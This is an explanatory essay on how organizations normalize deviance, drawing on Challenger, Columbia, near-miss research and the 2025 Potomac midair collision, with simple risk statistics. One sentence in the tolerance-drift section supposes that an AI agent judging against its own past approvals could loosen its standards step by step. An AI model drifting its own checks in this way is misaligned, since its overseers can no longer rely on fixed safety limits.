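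Vaughan began with a harsher view than the Commission's. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) reports that she chose the case as an example of managers breaking rules to meet a schedule. About halfway through a year of reading the testimony, she decided that the apparent violations were consistent with NASA's rules. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had also signed the earlier recommendations to fly. If managers had believed they were taking a deadly gamble, they could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was for 40 to 50°F. Vaughan concluded that the disaster happened because people conformed to what their workplace expected of them.

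Vaughan's account explains the years from 1981 to early 1985 better than any theory of wrongdoing. Even Boisjoly testified that he had a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly within the range of past experience. Her claim that managers followed every launch-decision rule is less convincing. The Commission cites a NASA requirement that launch constraints be reported to Level II, yet neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the O-ring constraint or its six waivers. Vaughan's claim may be true if that requirement does not count as a launch-decision rule.

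*Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (Meiksins, 1997) finds Vaughan mostly persuasive but objects that people can follow rules and still behave badly. It also notes that Vaughan had limited access to what went on inside Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the formal documents suggest. The 1985 memos give this some support. Thiokol's engineers were writing "HELP!" to each other while the company certified its boosters as ready, so the company had not simply come to see the damage as normal. Ebeling had told colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until someone fixed the seals. When asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

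Boisjoly attributed the decision to pressure. He told the Commission that he felt it in the tone of NASA's comments during the call, and that Thiokol's managers had made a tough decision under it. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex technologies, likewise objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what she should have attributed to power. Power best explains the half-hour in which Thiokol changed its mind. Its customer had expressed displeasure, and four managers overruled the two engineers who were still objecting, with no new data from a test or a flight. Mason denied that NASA's remarks made much difference to him, but Lund said that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed.

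Managers' power over engineers explains much less about the earlier flights, because the engineers recommended launching and nobody had to overrule them. Vaughan's *System Effects* still faults the Commission for leaving that power out. Her evidence suggests that the engineers were not united, since some favored the launch and all but two agreed that Thiokol's analysis was flawed. Boisjoly, however, testified that nobody in the room in Utah ever made a positive statement for launching.

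Each explanation fits a different part of the story best. Because seal damage had been accepted for years, by January 1986 people had to justify stopping flights rather than continuing them. The engineers who wanted to stop no longer considered the damage normal, and they said so. They lost because they had to persuade a customer through their own managers, and they lacked evidence that their company and the customer had not made time to collect. The people who might have asked for a delay did not hear the argument.

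### A term that came to mean rule-breaking

"Normalization of deviance" is now used so widely that Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed how people apply it in high-risk industries, and its meaning has shifted. Vaughan used "deviance" to mean hardware behavior that departed from design predictions, which people accepted while following their procedures. But *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, a recent article in Columbia Magazine, from the university where Vaughan has taught, describes the deviations as departures from "safety protocols". AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, compares the idea to status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. It also attributes part of the disaster to "a tendency toward secrecy" within groups at NASA, although Vaughan's structural secrecy does not require anyone to be secretive.

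The looser meaning is useful for some purposes. If everyone on a hospital ward has stopped doing a required check, an inspector can find the problem by comparing what people do with the rules. But an inspector going through the booster project's paperwork in 1984 could have found a problem report, a calculation, a laboratory test and the right signatures. To see the danger, the inspector would have had to go back to the original design and ask why the O-rings were eroding at all.

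## Why surviving an anomaly makes the next one seem safer

The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and Lawrence Mulloy cited that record against Thiokol's proposed temperature limit. The record was some evidence of safety, since a very dangerous shuttle would probably have failed sooner, but a moderately dangerous one could easily have completed 24 flights too.

### What 24 safe flights can show

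Suppose the chance of losing the shuttle is *p* on every flight, and the outcome of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see how dangerous the shuttle could have been, we can ask what value of *p* would give 24 safe flights only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

This 11.7% is the 95% upper bound on the loss rate, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record. At that rate, NASA would lose a shuttle about every eight or nine flights. Dividing three by the number of safe trials gives a quick approximation of the bound, here 12.5%. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might think a technique safe because it has not yet harmed anyone.

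Unlike an upper bound, a best guess requires an assumption about the risk before the first flight. A common one is that every loss rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *n* safe flights, we weight each possible rate by how well it fits the record, and the average is 1/(*n* + 2). For 24 flights that is 1/26, or about 3.8%. This starting assumption is pessimistic, because it implies a 50% chance of losing the first flight. Someone with more confidence in the engineers would get a lower estimate, but mostly because of that confidence rather than the flight record.

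The 24 safe flights did little to show whether the engineers' risk estimate of 1 in 100 or management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, because that record was likely under either one. It had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if management was. By the rule of three, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to bring the upper bound on the risk down to management's figure.

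Both calculations assume that the risk never changes. The joints on Challenger's final flight were much colder than on any earlier shuttle flight, so the earlier flights had not really tested the same risk.

The calculations are also based only on whether the shuttle came back, not on its condition. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a seal is sound and think there is a 10% chance that it is marginal. A sound seal would fail on 1 flight in 1,000 and show damage on 5% of safe flights. A marginal seal would fail on 1 flight in 25 and show damage on 40% of safe flights. Now a shuttle returns safely with a damaged seal. Engineers who consider only the safe return should become slightly more confident that the seal is sound, from 90% to 90.4%. Engineers who also consider the damage should drop to 54%, and their estimate of the chance of losing the next flight should rise from about 0.5% to 1.9%.

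Surviving damage is some evidence that the damage is survivable. Seven flights had returned with damaged O-rings in the field joints, and if such damage had usually been fatal, NASA would have found out earlier. But with only seven survivals, the chance that damage would destroy the shuttle could still have been as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. Feynman also warned that equipment that deviates from its design in a way nobody fully understands may deviate further next time.

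### How a tolerance drifts

A series of decisions that each look sensible can take a group a long way from where it began. For example, inspectors might find a 10 mm crack in a machine part, not knowing that the part will break when the crack reaches 25 mm. They decide to accept any crack that is no more than 20% longer than the last one they accepted.

| Inspection | Crack length | Increase since last accepted | Increase since the first |
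|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 mm | – | – |
| 2 | 12.0 mm | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 14.4 mm | 20% | 44% |
| 4 | 17.3 mm | 20% | 73% |
| 5 | 20.7 mm | 20% | 107% |
| 6 | 24.9 mm | 20% | 149% |

The inspectors approve the part six times, and it breaks before the seventh inspection. If they had compared each crack with the first one, the same 20% allowance would have set a limit of 12 mm, and they would have stopped the machine at the third inspection with more than 10 mm to spare.

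This can happen even if the crack doesn't grow steadily. If measurements vary at random and the inspectors accept any reading close to the worst so far, the standard loosens after an unusually bad reading and never tightens after a good one. An AI agent that based its decisions on its own past approvals could drift in the same way.

A fixed limit may start as little more than a guess, and holding to it can mean stopping for harmless cracks. The inspectors can reasonably raise the limit if they learn something new about the part, for instance by testing a similar one until it breaks, but they shouldn't raise it merely because the last crack didn't cause an accident.

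### Three theories of success

*Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), by William Starbuck and Frances Milliken (who later wrote about organizational silence), describes three theories people might hold about how repeated success affects the chance of future success. The first is that it has no effect. The second is that it makes further success more likely, perhaps because it shows competence. The third is that it makes further success less likely, because people grow complacent and cut their margins.

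Starbuck and Milliken used "fine-tuning the odds" to mean gradually adjusting a working system to make it cheaper or faster. Engineers add safety margins because they know their calculations may be wrong. Managers try to eliminate waste, and a margin that nobody has needed looks like waste. Each time the system works after a cut, managers infer that the old margin was larger than necessary and cut again, until something breaks and they learn how much margin they needed.

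Each theory is right in some circumstances. The first fits a fair die, whose odds everyone knows. The second fits a system with fixed but unknown odds, which is why the 1/(*n* + 2) estimate falls with every safe flight. The third fits a system that people change in response to its success. Suppose the chance of a loss starts at 1%, and managers respond to each safe flight with cutbacks that multiply it by 1.1. There is about a 40% chance that the first 24 flights will all be safe. The 25th then carries a risk of almost 10%, but the 1/(*n* + 2) estimate, which assumes a constant risk, is only 3.8%. The managers would grow more confident with each safe flight, even though their own decisions were making the shuttle more dangerous.

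### Near misses judged as successes

A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks under time pressure. Depending on the version, the mission succeeded, narrowly escaped failure or failed. In the near-miss version, a design flaw caused trouble, but the position of the sun happened to save the mission. Participants rated this manager about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and both much higher than the one whose mission had failed.

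This may partly reflect a broader tendency to judge decisions by their results. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated Baron and Hershey's 1988 experiment, this time with 692 participants, who rated the same decision higher when it turned out well. But the near miss should have worried the raters more than the smooth success did, because it showed that the flaw was real. In the smooth version, the skipped checks might have found nothing.

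Rating a manager is different from taking a risk, so Dillon and Tinsley also had participants operate a simulated Mars rover. Two groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described the result in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, *How to Avoid Catastrophe*. Participants learned that a severe storm was very likely and had a 40% chance of causing catastrophic wheel failure. Three-quarters of those who knew about the near misses chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

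The drivers may have been reasoning well. If they fully trusted the 40% figure, the earlier storms should have made no difference, but if they thought it might be wrong, the rover's survival was a reason to lower it. Someone who considered 40% and 10% equally likely to be the true risk would start with an average estimate of 25% and lower it to about 17% after three safe crossings.

Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people who knew of near misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. This is good evidence of bias, because someone who had learned from the earlier storms should have changed the estimate as well as the decision. Dillon and Tinsley speculated that the feeling of risk comes from quick association and the stated probability from following rules, which would explain how one can change without the other.

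Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from the 1970s suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck became more willing to let their insurance lapse. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether such a reaction is a mistake, because some people may have drawn too much comfort from a lucky escape while others may have learned that their house stood on slightly higher ground than they had thought.

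People can also underestimate a danger because they have not experienced it. A disaster with a 1 in 25 chance of happening on each trial will be absent from about two-thirds of ten-trial runs. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found that people who learned about a gamble by sampling it gave rare outcomes too little weight, while people who read a description of the odds gave them too much. Small samples explained part of the difference. An engineer who has seen no accidents in five years could underestimate the risk in the same way, without misreading anything that happened. Showing the engineer the industry's full accident record should correct this, but it would help less with someone who feels safe regardless of the statistics.

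The same near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for safety professionals, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and describes the reassuring interpretation as much more common. For example, if a falling tree lands beside a house, the homeowner can conclude that the house is in a good spot, or that a slightly different wind would have put the tree through the roof.

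An organization can encourage the second interpretation. Three studies in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) found that messages from the organization led MBA students and NASA managers to judge near misses more critically. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* extends the idea to a climate for safety, in which people believe that the organization takes safety seriously. How long a message keeps working is less clear, because participants read it shortly before judging a case, while an engineer may have seen the same message on a poster for years.

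Airlines seem to learn from near misses mainly when the danger is obvious. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they improved after accidents and clearly dangerous near misses, but not after less alarming ones. Madsen said that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights (Claims Journal, *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses*, 2016). Reacting strongly to every error would be impractical, so airlines need a way to identify those that could have ended badly. According to Georgetown University's account of the study, successful organizations also turn their existing practices into routines and search less for improvements, much as in Starbuck and Milliken's third theory.

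### Close approaches over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet, operated by PSA Airlines, was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path that followed the river's east bank and passed beneath the approach to that runway. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, published its final report a year later.

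A helicopter flying over the shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal approach, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had not designed the route to keep the two apart. Controllers relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. According to the NTSB, this practice became the main way of managing mixed traffic through a "gradual normalization." An Army pilot testified that nobody would reasonably expect an altitude error of 50 or 70 feet to be catastrophic. That was true almost anywhere else, but on this route the aircraft collided at about 278 feet, roughly 78 feet above the helicopter's maximum altitude.

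Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The counts come from radar and do not show whether the pilots could see each other, so many of the 15,214 were probably routine, but the 85 closest are harder to dismiss. By the zero-failure calculation, 85 passes without a collision put an upper bound of about 3.5% on the chance of a collision per pass. There were about 26 such passes a year, so the safe record could not by itself rule out a rate of nearly one collision a year.

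The tower's controllers did treat a near miss as a warning. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group that proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway. One member told investigators that the proposal went to the tower's manager, but knew of no formal reply. Another remembered hearing that the route had to stay where it was for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB could not obtain any record of the requests or the answers.

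The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft would collide. The FAA declined because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement". It also could not document the annual chart reviews that its own rules required.

The FAA's automated system for finding risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. They mostly checked whether people had followed the rules, and aircraft under visual separation could pass close to each other without breaking any.

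One available statistic was misleadingly reassuring. When another aircraft gets too close to an airliner, a warning system in the airliner's cockpit can instruct the pilots to climb or descend. Over the five years to February 2025, pilots received these instructions on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system doesn't give them to an airplane descending below 900 feet, and airplanes landing on runway 33 were well below that when they crossed Route 4.

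The Army had even less information. It did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety monitoring, and its near-miss database contained no reports from the area. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Many probably never knew they had been in a near miss, because the alarm sounded in the airplane and nobody routinely told the helicopter's operator. When one operator learned that its helicopters were setting off these alarms, it changed its procedures. Fear does not seem to be why the brigade's pilots filed no reports, since the NTSB found that pilots in the unit felt comfortable raising concerns. Radar data examined after the accident showed that about half of helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

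PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and some cockpit alerts but had no access to the radar counts. It did not identify a heightened risk of colliding with a helicopter. The FAA had access to nearly all the data, and its officials acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the signs. Some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety issues, although the tower's controllers said they were comfortable reporting them.

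Tinsley attributes failures to learn from near misses sometimes to dysfunctional leadership and sometimes to more basic psychology. Either could explain the FAA's inaction. If its managers had examined the close approaches and become less worried with each safe year, they would have made the same mistake as the rover's drivers. If they had never put the numbers together, they would have drawn no conclusion from them. To tell which happened, investigators would need the managers' estimates of collision risk over the years, or a number of close approaches that the managers had agreed in advance would make them act. The FAA apparently had neither, and the aviation industry had no standard measure of when aircraft are "too close". The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition and publish a database of the encounters that meet it.

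## Columbia: how a foam strike was judged not urgent

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA again had a long record of damage that had not yet destroyed a shuttle. Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 for 16 days of scientific research. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, 15 days after NASA learned of the strike, hot air entered through the damage as Columbia was returning and melted the wing's aluminum structure. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its planned landing, killing all seven people aboard. The fullest account is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

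### Foam, tiles and panels

The fuel tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Foam kept the propellants from boiling and stopped thick ice from forming on the tank and breaking off at launch. Workers sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam but shaped thicker pieces by hand around certain fittings. Two of these pieces, the bipod ramps, covered a forward attachment between the tank and the shuttle.

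Tiles protected the shuttle's underside from the heat of re-entry. Some parts of the heat shield were so delicate that light pressure from a thumbnail left a mark. The front edges of the wings had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a different material that many people at NASA thought foam could not harm.

The original design rules barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle and required the heat shield to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds. A foam block of the size and speed investigators later used in tests carries about 15,000 foot-pounds of energy, roughly 2.5 million times as much. The heat shield was much tougher than the rules required, but NASA had never tested what a large piece of foam would do to an RCC panel.

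### From a violation to a repair job

Debris hit the shuttle on every flight. After the first one, in 1981, NASA replaced more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had expected so much debris. In 1983 a tank lost a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam from its left bipod ramp. NASA called this an in-flight anomaly, which meant someone had to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles, although nobody had corrected the cause of the foam loss.

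After another bipod loss in 1992, one NASA office closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk", and another office closed its own as "not considered a flight or safety issue". The Board found that managers came to confuse a danger that someone had decided to live with and the absence of danger. They also called foam strikes "in-family", meaning within past experience, and a "turnaround" issue, meaning a matter of repairs between flights. This was easy to do because NASA had always budgeted for replacing tiles.

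A strike in 1988 should have made foam and other debris seem more dangerous. Debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis and left 707 marks on the shuttle. The day after launch, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The missing tile had covered a thick aluminum plate, and the commander later said the heat might have burned through if the plate had not been there. NASA improved the booster material and closed the problem.

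On 7 October 2002, a piece of bipod foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off Atlantis's tank and gouged a booster's attachment ring. The group that reviewed launch film recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it had noticed. Program managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. This label allowed them to set a deadline after the next launch, and they later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight.

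At a readiness review on 31 October, the tank office argued that foam had caused no "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. The flight record was weak evidence of safety because NASA then knew of only four flights that had lost bipod foam. With no shuttle destroyed in those four flights, the zero-failure calculation puts the chance that such a loss would destroy a shuttle at up to 53%, at 95% confidence.

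NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. It left out most of the earlier losses and treated the two ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although only the left one was known to have shed any. The Board later found seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%.

The reviewers insisted on calling the foam an "accepted risk", which formally acknowledged some danger, but they approved the next flight without any change to the tank. Because the October foam loss was classified only as an action, the rules did not require Columbia's readiness review to discuss it, and the review documents do not mention it.

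The schedule gave managers a reason to prefer the milder label. NASA was trying to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress by launching a section of the space station no later than 19 February 2004, and headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure. The workforce disagreed, and the Board believed them, but it wrote only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" decisions about the foam.

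### The first weekend

The film reviewers noticed the strike on Columbia on 17 January, the morning after launch. They had never seen such a large piece of foam hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera clearly showed the point of impact. Bob Page, who led the group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, about getting military pictures of the wing in orbit.

That afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, two senior managers decided the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend. They were Ralph Roe, who ran vehicle engineering for the shuttle program, and Bill Reeves of United Space Alliance, the main contractor. According to a log entry, one reason for their low concern was the toughness of the RCC.

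Engineers first classified the strike as "out-of-family", or outside past experience. NASA's procedures then called for a "tiger team" working under program managers. Instead, the engineers became a Debris Assessment Team, led by Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance. Managers gave the team a deadline of 24 January but almost no direction, and nobody senior was responsible for getting its questions answered.

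Boeing's analysts worked through the weekend anyway. They estimated that the foam was about 20 inches long and had hit the wing at roughly 750 feet per second, and both estimates proved accurate. On Sunday Rocha emailed an engineering manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but never got an answer.

### A formula outside its range

The analysts estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile:

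*p* = 0.0195 · (*L*/*d*)^0.45 · *d* · *ρ*₁^0.27 · (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) · *ρ*₂^(1/6)).

Here *p* is the depth, and *L*, *d* and *ρ*₁ are the debris's length, diameter and density. *V* is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S* and *ρ*₂ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had fitted the formula to test results, so it was reliable only for impacts similar to those in the tests.

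The largest test pieces had a volume of 3 cubic inches. The Board put Columbia's foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the volume of those pieces, and the team at the time thought it might be 640 times. For debris of the same shape, the depth Crater predicts rises in proportion to the diameter. A piece with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as wide, so the predicted hole is 7.4 times as deep. No test had shown whether this held for large pieces, or for groups of tiles rather than single ones.

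Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which could have exposed the aluminum underneath. The team discounted this result because Crater had overpredicted damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both were reasonable arguments about small debris. But the team dismissed Crater's most alarming prediction by assuming that it also overpredicted damage from debris this large, which nobody had checked.

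The analysis of the RCC panels was weaker still. It used a similar formula, fitted to tests with small pieces of ice, which predicted that debris would go through a panel if it hit at more than 15 degrees. In one scenario, the foam hit at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice, and they did no further RCC analysis. The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it here, but did not consult the company's more experienced analysts in California.

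### Three requests for pictures

Knowing exactly where the foam had hit would have removed much of the uncertainty, because some parts of the wing were more vulnerable than others. Between 17 and 21 January, engineers asked for pictures by three routes:

| Date | Who asked whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Page asked Hale | Hale agreed to explore the idea and called a Defense Department representative on 22 January. NASA withdrew the request that morning. |
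| 21 January | Bob White of United Space Alliance asked Lambert Austin, NASA's head of shuttle systems integration | Austin called a military liaison office, describing the call as information-gathering. NASA stopped this effort too. |
| 21 January | Rocha asked Paul Shack, a manager in NASA's engineering directorate | Shack replied the next day that the shuttle program was not requesting outside pictures. |

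The Mission Management Team had authority over the flight. Its rules called for daily meetings, but it met five times in 16 days. At the 21 January meeting, its chair, Linda Ham, said of the strike that "there is not much we can do about it". She asked for NASA's stated reasons for flying after the October foam loss, which would matter for the next launch. When she received them, she wrote to her boss, Ron Dittemore, that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Ham and Dittemore had both attended the review that accepted that rationale.

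On the morning of 22 January, Austin told Ham about the calls to the military. Ham asked several managers, who had the rank to state a "requirement" for pictures, whether anyone had one. They said no, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, whose lower-ranking engineers needed the pictures, and later said she had not known that the team wanted them.

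Rocha's team had made its request through the engineering directorate because it had little contact with the mission managers. As a result, program managers saw the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed. Page and White had also made their requests informally, and NASA later asked the military to ensure that future requests came through "official channels". Ham and Roe, however, relied on informal conversations with Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert who thought the damage would only require repairs after landing. Schomburg was not an expert on RCC, which the foam may have hit.

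When the team met that afternoon, members who knew of the refusal thought it was a response to their own request, which was only partly true. Madera had heard that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked what this meant, most of the team shrugged. They wanted pictures to find out whether the wing was dangerously damaged, but apparently had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get them. The pictures could have given NASA a basis for judging how urgent the problem was. A NASA official later told a hearing that the agency "had no basis upon which to determine urgency", according to a transcript published by SpaceRef.

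The managers also assumed that pictures would not be clear enough to help, although nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could show. Ham said, according to notes obtained by the Board, that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it", but no one had checked whether anything could be done.

Later that day Ham asked whether foam was too light ever to cause dangerous damage. Austin's reply began "NO", and he listed the RCC panels among the critical areas. Even Schomburg wrote that a large enough piece could destroy the shuttle if it hit one of a few hundred tile locations. So the managers knew that foam could be deadly, but they trusted Schomburg's judgment that this piece had not done serious damage.

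### How the uncertainty disappeared

The team presented its results at 7 a.m. on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting the mission. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and were using Crater far outside its tested range. The charts dealt mainly with tiles. The team had considered adding a slide about wanting pictures but dropped the idea.

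An hour later McCormack summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam and where it had hit, but he did not explain that the foam was hundreds of times larger than Crater's test pieces. Ham asked whether "no burn-through" meant no catastrophic damage, and McCormack agreed. He then said the shuttle could have lost a whole tile or more. Ham asked whether that would be "a turnaround issue only", and McCormack again agreed.

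Nobody on the management team asked a technical question. A log entry soon afterward recorded the "bottom line" as no apparent safety issue, and the official minutes did not mention the strike. In little more than an hour, the lack of proof that the strike was dangerous had turned into a conclusion that it was safe. McCormack had not hidden the uncertainty, but Ham asked how the strike would affect the schedule, and his answers left the uncertainty out.

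Mission Control had already emailed Columbia's commander and pilot on 23 January about the foam strike, mainly so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. The email said the strike was otherwise "not even worth mentioning" and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### Engineers who spoke and engineers who held back

Page, White and Rocha all spoke up, Rocha forcefully. In an email on 21 January he asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" The next morning he warned his managers that the possibilities ranged from minimal damage to "horrible" and that analysis would remain very uncertain without better pictures. The people who received these messages had some authority, but they did not get him the pictures.

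After learning of the refusal, Rocha wrote another email calling it "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and quoting NASA's safety posters, which said, "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but did not send it because, he told the Board, he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte of Mission Operations offered to pursue the pictures through her own office. Rocha declined because he thought the program's managers would still refuse without definitive data. Conte raised the matter anyway with a flight director, Leroy Cain, who asked a colleague and then declared it "a dead issue".

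Rocha spoke up at first but then held back, mainly because speaking up had not worked. Fear probably mattered too. Members of his team told the Board that people who challenged the accepted view of shuttle safety risked ridicule from colleagues and managers.

By 26 January, Rocha had become more comfortable. After talking to Boeing's analysts, he wrote that the last scenario showed no danger to the flight. The next day a manager asked several engineers whether they agreed, and all of them did, though they still wanted pictures. If Ham had called Rocha on 22 January, she would have heard serious alarm, but by 27 January she would have heard that the shuttle was probably safe. To learn how much doubt remained, she would have had to ask what evidence the engineers lacked.

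Engineers at NASA's Langley center worried about the landing gear. One of them, Robert Daugherty, arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tires, which showed that the crew could survive. He sent the favorable results widely but shared the worst scenarios only with his own managers and a few engineers in Houston. None of these concerns reached the Mission Management Team. Holding back the worst scenarios resembles the mum effect, although Daugherty may have thought them too speculative to share more widely.

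The military again offered to take pictures late in the flight. William Readdy, who headed human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, accepted on 29 January, but only at low priority because managers had already decided that the strike was not a danger. The military took no pictures.

### What the foam could do, and what NASA could have done

In one test after the accident, on 6 June 2003, investigators fired a 1.68-pound piece of foam at 768 feet per second into an RCC panel that had flown on Discovery. Warwick reported in Flightglobal that the foam hit at about 20 degrees and left a three-inch crack through the panel. The assessment team had judged that foam would not penetrate RCC at angles up to 21 degrees.

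In a later test at 777 feet per second, the foam block hit the panel with its flat side instead of a corner, and this time it made a hole. Warwick reported that investigators thought the hole was larger than the one in Columbia's wing, but still within the range that could have caused the accident. The tests could not reproduce the exact strike, but they disproved the belief that foam could not seriously damage RCC.

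The Board asked NASA to work out whether it could have saved the crew if it had found the damage early. In one plan, astronauts would have packed the hole with metal and a bag of water, which would have frozen in place. NASA rated this repair "high risk" because nobody could verify that it would survive re-entry.

A rescue by Atlantis was more promising. Workers were already preparing Atlantis for launch on 1 March, and by working around the clock they could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew could have made their carbon dioxide filters last until 15 February by limiting their activity. Atlantis would have carried four astronauts, flown close to Columbia and brought Columbia's crew across by spacewalk. The countdown would have had to go flawlessly, and NASA would have had to accept exposing Atlantis to the same foam problem.

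It also required NASA to be certain of the damage before 22 January, the seventh day of the flight. Ham stopped the request for pictures that morning, so pictures taken later that day would already have been slightly late by this timetable. The five days between Page's request and Hale's call may have mattered as much as the cancellation. Even early pictures might not have been clear enough. NASA's plan assumed they would not be and relied instead on a spacewalk on the fifth day to inspect the wing.

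The Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told a Senate committee in May 2003 that it was "inconceivable" that NASA could have done nothing, according to The Washington Times (2003). However, Furniss reported that Gehman also testified that nobody knew whether the pictures would have changed the outcome.

### How far Columbia repeated Challenger

Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, saw "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter to them. The board found the same normalization of deviance in both cases. Diane Vaughan largely wrote the chapter, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so it is not independent support for her theory.

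Much of the comparison with Challenger is accurate. In both cases NASA accepted damage that the design did not allow, and treated each safe flight as a reason to accept more. Shortly before each accident, managers approved further flights after an unusually serious warning (blackened grease in January 1985 and foam loss in October 2002). Engineers then had to prove that flying was dangerous, when managers would normally have had to show that it was safe.

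One parallel between Columbia and Challenger is weaker than the Board thought. The Board described NASA as lowering the booster joint's official risk rating before Challenger, much as it later lowered the status of the October foam loss. But according to the Presidential Commission, NASA had made that rating more severe in 1982. The mistaken closure of the O-ring problem five days before Challenger's launch is a closer match.

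Thiokol's engineers had also objected more strongly than Columbia's. They had been writing alarmed memos about the seals for months, and on the night before the Challenger launch their company initially recommended a delay. The Board found no similar record of growing concern about foam. Columbia's engineers asked for information, never formally declared the shuttle unsafe, and eventually agreed that it was probably safe. Normalization had apparently gone further with the foam, since even the people who worried about this strike had not spent years warning about foam.

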